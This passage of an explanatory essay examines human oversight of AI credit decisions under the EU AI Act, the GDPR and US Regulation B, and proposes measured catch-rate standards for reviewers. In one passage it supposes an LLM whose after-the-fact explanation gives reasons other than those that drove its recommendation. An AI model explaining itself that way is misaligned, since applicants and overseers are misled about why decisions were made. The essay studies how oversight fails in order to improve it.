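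The directors can make that choice once and have software apply it to every application. Leaving the choice to individual officers could reduce accountability, since three officers might use three different limits without saying so. Involving an officer also does not ensure that she makes the choice, since the practitioners in Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment usually picked whichever option the AI agent favoured. A fixed limit will sometimes produce a result the directors never intended, for example after a flood closes every shop in a town, so the lender still needs a way to send unusual cases to a person.

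### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI according to its risks and imposes extra duties for systems it classes as "high-risk". Annex III lists many of these, including AI that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness, except when it is used to detect financial fraud. Article 14 covers human oversight, Article 26 covers the duties of firms that use high-risk AI, and Article 86 covers explanations. The European Commission publishes the amended text online.

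Article 14 mainly places duties on the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for faults, "remain aware" of automation bias, and interpret output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely.

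None of this requires a person to approve each output. By contrast, a separate paragraph on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, generally bars a firm from acting on a match until two competent people have confirmed it. The legislators evidently knew how to require a check on every case but did not do so for credit scoring. A lender could therefore satisfy Article 14 by letting decisions take effect by default while an officer can intervene, if this suits the system's risks and degree of autonomy.

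Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a firm that uses high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The firm must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell individuals when it uses the system to help make decisions about them. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that firms often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart can show that a credit officer is responsible for the AI, but not that she has time to read its output or permission to reject it. A lender that builds its own scoring system and puts it into use under its own name is also a provider, so it has a provider's duties as well as a user's.

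These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, postponed them. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The regulation attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

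Systems that private firms already use on the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A lender that introduces a credit-scoring system in mid-2027 and keeps the same design might never have to comply with Article 14. Replacing the underlying LLM could count as a significant change, but the regulation does not specify this. The exemption gives firms a reason to keep an old design, even if a newer one would be more accurate or easier to oversee.

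The same regulation weakened a duty that already applied. Firms used to have to ensure that staff who use AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

### When a use counts as high-risk

A firm cannot avoid the high-risk class just by adding a reviewer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base classification on what the system is for, which human involvement does not change. If several AI components together influence a decision about an individual, the Commission would assess them as a single system, so splitting a scoring tool into harmless-looking parts would not avoid the high-risk class either.

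However, human involvement can affect whether a system is exempt from the high-risk class. A system with a listed purpose may be exempt if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile individuals. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a tool that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits. The tool is exempt because it only summarises and because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

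If the Commission treated loans in the same way, a tool that only summarised an individual's bank statements could be exempt, as long as officers had to review the statements themselves. A tool that also recommended whether to lend would probably not qualify. The review requirement is sensible, because an officer who reads only the summary cannot tell what it leaves out. But lenders use summaries to save time, and a lender whose officers stopped reading the statements could lose the exemption.

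Most of the lender's work falls outside the high-risk class because the draft guidelines exclude AI that assesses only companies, using their own data and accounts. The exclusion still applies if the lender checks the creditworthiness of an owner who backs the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. Sole traders count as individuals, but a system that scores a sole trader's business using only business data is also excluded.

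### Decisions about individuals under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives individuals the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as a refusal of credit. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In those cases, human involvement can come after the automated decision.

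The Court of Justice made the rule harder to avoid in its SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023, which Baum and Laux cite on the difference between preparing a decision and making one. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the rule would not apply to the agency, and the bank might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

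A signature at the end of the process may therefore come too late if a score has already settled the outcome. It is less clear how the ruling applies to a recommendation from the lender's own LLM that an officer almost always follows. If she signs without reading anything, the lender would struggle to show that a person had decided. But a high rate of agreement does not prove that she signs without reading, because a careful officer would also agree with a very accurate AI nearly every time. Records of the documents she opened and the cases where she disagreed would be better evidence.

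The GDPR also covers explanations. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on automated decisions, points out that Article 86 of the AI Act applies only when a person has no right to an explanation under the GDPR. In its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling of February 2025, the Court of Justice held that a person can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles a firm actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough.

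Article 86 could fill a gap where a person makes the final decision with help from high-risk AI. It entitles the affected individual to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The EU did not postpone Article 86, so on its face it has applied since August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk have been postponed. It may therefore have little practical effect on lending until December 2027.

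In Britain, which has its own version of the GDPR, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more automated decisions than Article 22 does, but keeps the right to human intervention.

### An American rule on giving reasons

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, covers loans to businesses as well as individuals. If a lender refuses a company with annual revenue of $1 million or less, it must notify the company within 30 days of receiving a completed application. It must also state its specific main reasons or tell the company that it can ask for them. A larger company gets written reasons only if it requests them.

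Regulation B does not require a person to read the application, but the lender's stated reasons must be the ones that led to the refusal. An LLM that writes its explanation after making a recommendation could give different reasons. Suppose it tells the haulage company that its profit margin is too low. The margin may really be 4%, so the sentence would pass claim-level verification, but the LLM might have recommended refusal because of a poor year from which the company has since recovered. The letter would then be accurate but still break the rule. An officer who reads only the letter could not detect this, so the lender would do better to base refusals on recorded criteria and generate the letter from those.

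### What the lender has to do

The table shows how the two EU laws would probably treat some of the lender's uses of AI if it also operated in the EU. The AI Act column follows the Commission's draft guidelines and examples, which could change.

| Use of AI | High-risk under the AI Act? | Does Article 22 of the GDPR apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending whether to lend to a limited company, from its accounts | No | No, because it protects individuals |
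| Scoring a sole trader's personal finances | Yes, with duties from 2 December 2027 | Yes, if no person genuinely decides |
| Valuing a building offered as security | No, if it assesses only the building | Probably not by itself |
| Telling a customer the early-repayment fee | No | No, because an answer is not a decision about the customer |
| Handling a complaint about a refused loan | No, unless it reassesses the person's creditworthiness | Possibly, if the complaint concerns an automated refusal of an individual |

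Neither law requires an officer to read the summary of the haulage company's accounts, though banking supervisors have their own rules on credit decisions. A mistake in that summary could lose the lender £200,000, far more than a mistake about a sole trader's £2,000 overdraft would. These laws are meant to protect individuals' rights, so they are a poor guide to where a firm's own money is most at risk. The haulage company has no rights under the GDPR, but its owner may have some if an automated check on her personal credit history leads to the refusal.

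### Whether oversight rules protect people

Rules that require human oversight can make matters worse if people cannot provide it. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued this in 2022 after surveying 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms. Margondai and colleagues summarise his conclusion as being that people largely cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. The policies can then legitimise flawed systems by creating a false sense of security. A public agency might buy an unreliable algorithm that it would otherwise have rejected, because an official will look at each result.

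Other researchers have since applied Green's argument to Article 14. The duty to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias looks especially weak, given that wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI in the trial described earlier. However, Article 14 also requires systems that people can oversee effectively, and a regulator could interpret this as requiring more than an on-screen warning.

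Oversight can also shift blame onto the overseer. *Flow-by-Flow* cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, a reviewer can take the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the firm and the system's designers.

The lender could easily put an officer in this position. In an earlier example, its workload tripled and officers had less than half the time they needed for checking. If a bad loan results, the file will show an officer's signature but not the shortage of time. Adding a second AI as a checker does not solve the problem. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that if nobody has verified the checker, a person who relies on it to approve an output is certifying something that nobody has reviewed.

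Nominal oversight does harm if it leads customers or regulators to relax, even when the AI makes fewer mistakes than people would. *Flow-by-Flow* answers the claim that it is otherwise harmless by arguing that the number of serious failures is what matters in high-stakes work, and that growing volume can raise this number even as accuracy improves. That is a good reason to limit how much a firm automates, but it doesn't justify keeping the signatures, since a reviewer who signs without reading doesn't prevent those failures.

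Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could review both. A private lender has no equivalent public process, but its board could demand the same evidence before approving a system.

### Requiring results instead of a person

Margondai and colleagues propose that regulators set measurable standards for the person and the AI together, instead of requiring a person to be present. A standard could cover the share of errors that reviewers catch, how often they intervene, and whether they keep up their skills, as pilots must. A firm could plant known errors, similar to the sentinel tasks described earlier, and measure what share of them reviewers catch.

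Suppose a rule required the lender to show, with 95% confidence, that its officers catch more than 80% of errors. If the lender planted 50 errors, the officers would have to find at least 45. Officers who catch 90% of errors on average would pass only 62% of the time. With 100 planted errors, they would need to find at least 87 and would pass 88% of the time. The test is therefore feasible for a firm that reviews thousands of outputs, but a small firm could fail it through bad luck.

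If a standard measured only the catch rate, officers could pass by rejecting nearly everything, so the rule would also need to limit how many sound outputs they reject. A firm that chooses its own planted errors has an incentive to choose obvious ones, so a regulator or outside auditor should supply them. Intervention rates would be an even poorer measure than the catch rate, for the reasons given earlier.

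A fixed catch rate also does not adjust for the AI's accuracy. If q is 10% and officers catch 80% of errors, 20 errors escape in every 1,000 outputs, and the lender complies. If q is 1% and nobody reviews the outputs, only 10 escape, but the lender breaks the rule. A limit on escaped errors would avoid this. If the limit were 10 per 1,000 outputs, officers would have to catch 90% of errors when q is 10% and half when q is 2%. At 1%, the lender could stop reviewing each output, as long as regular audits showed that q stayed there.

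Such a limit would let firms benefit from a more accurate AI, but it would treat all missed errors alike unless it gave serious ones more weight. It would also not help an applicant whose case is one of the ten. A regulator could combine the limit with a right to reasons for the decision and an appeal to a person with the time and authority to change it.
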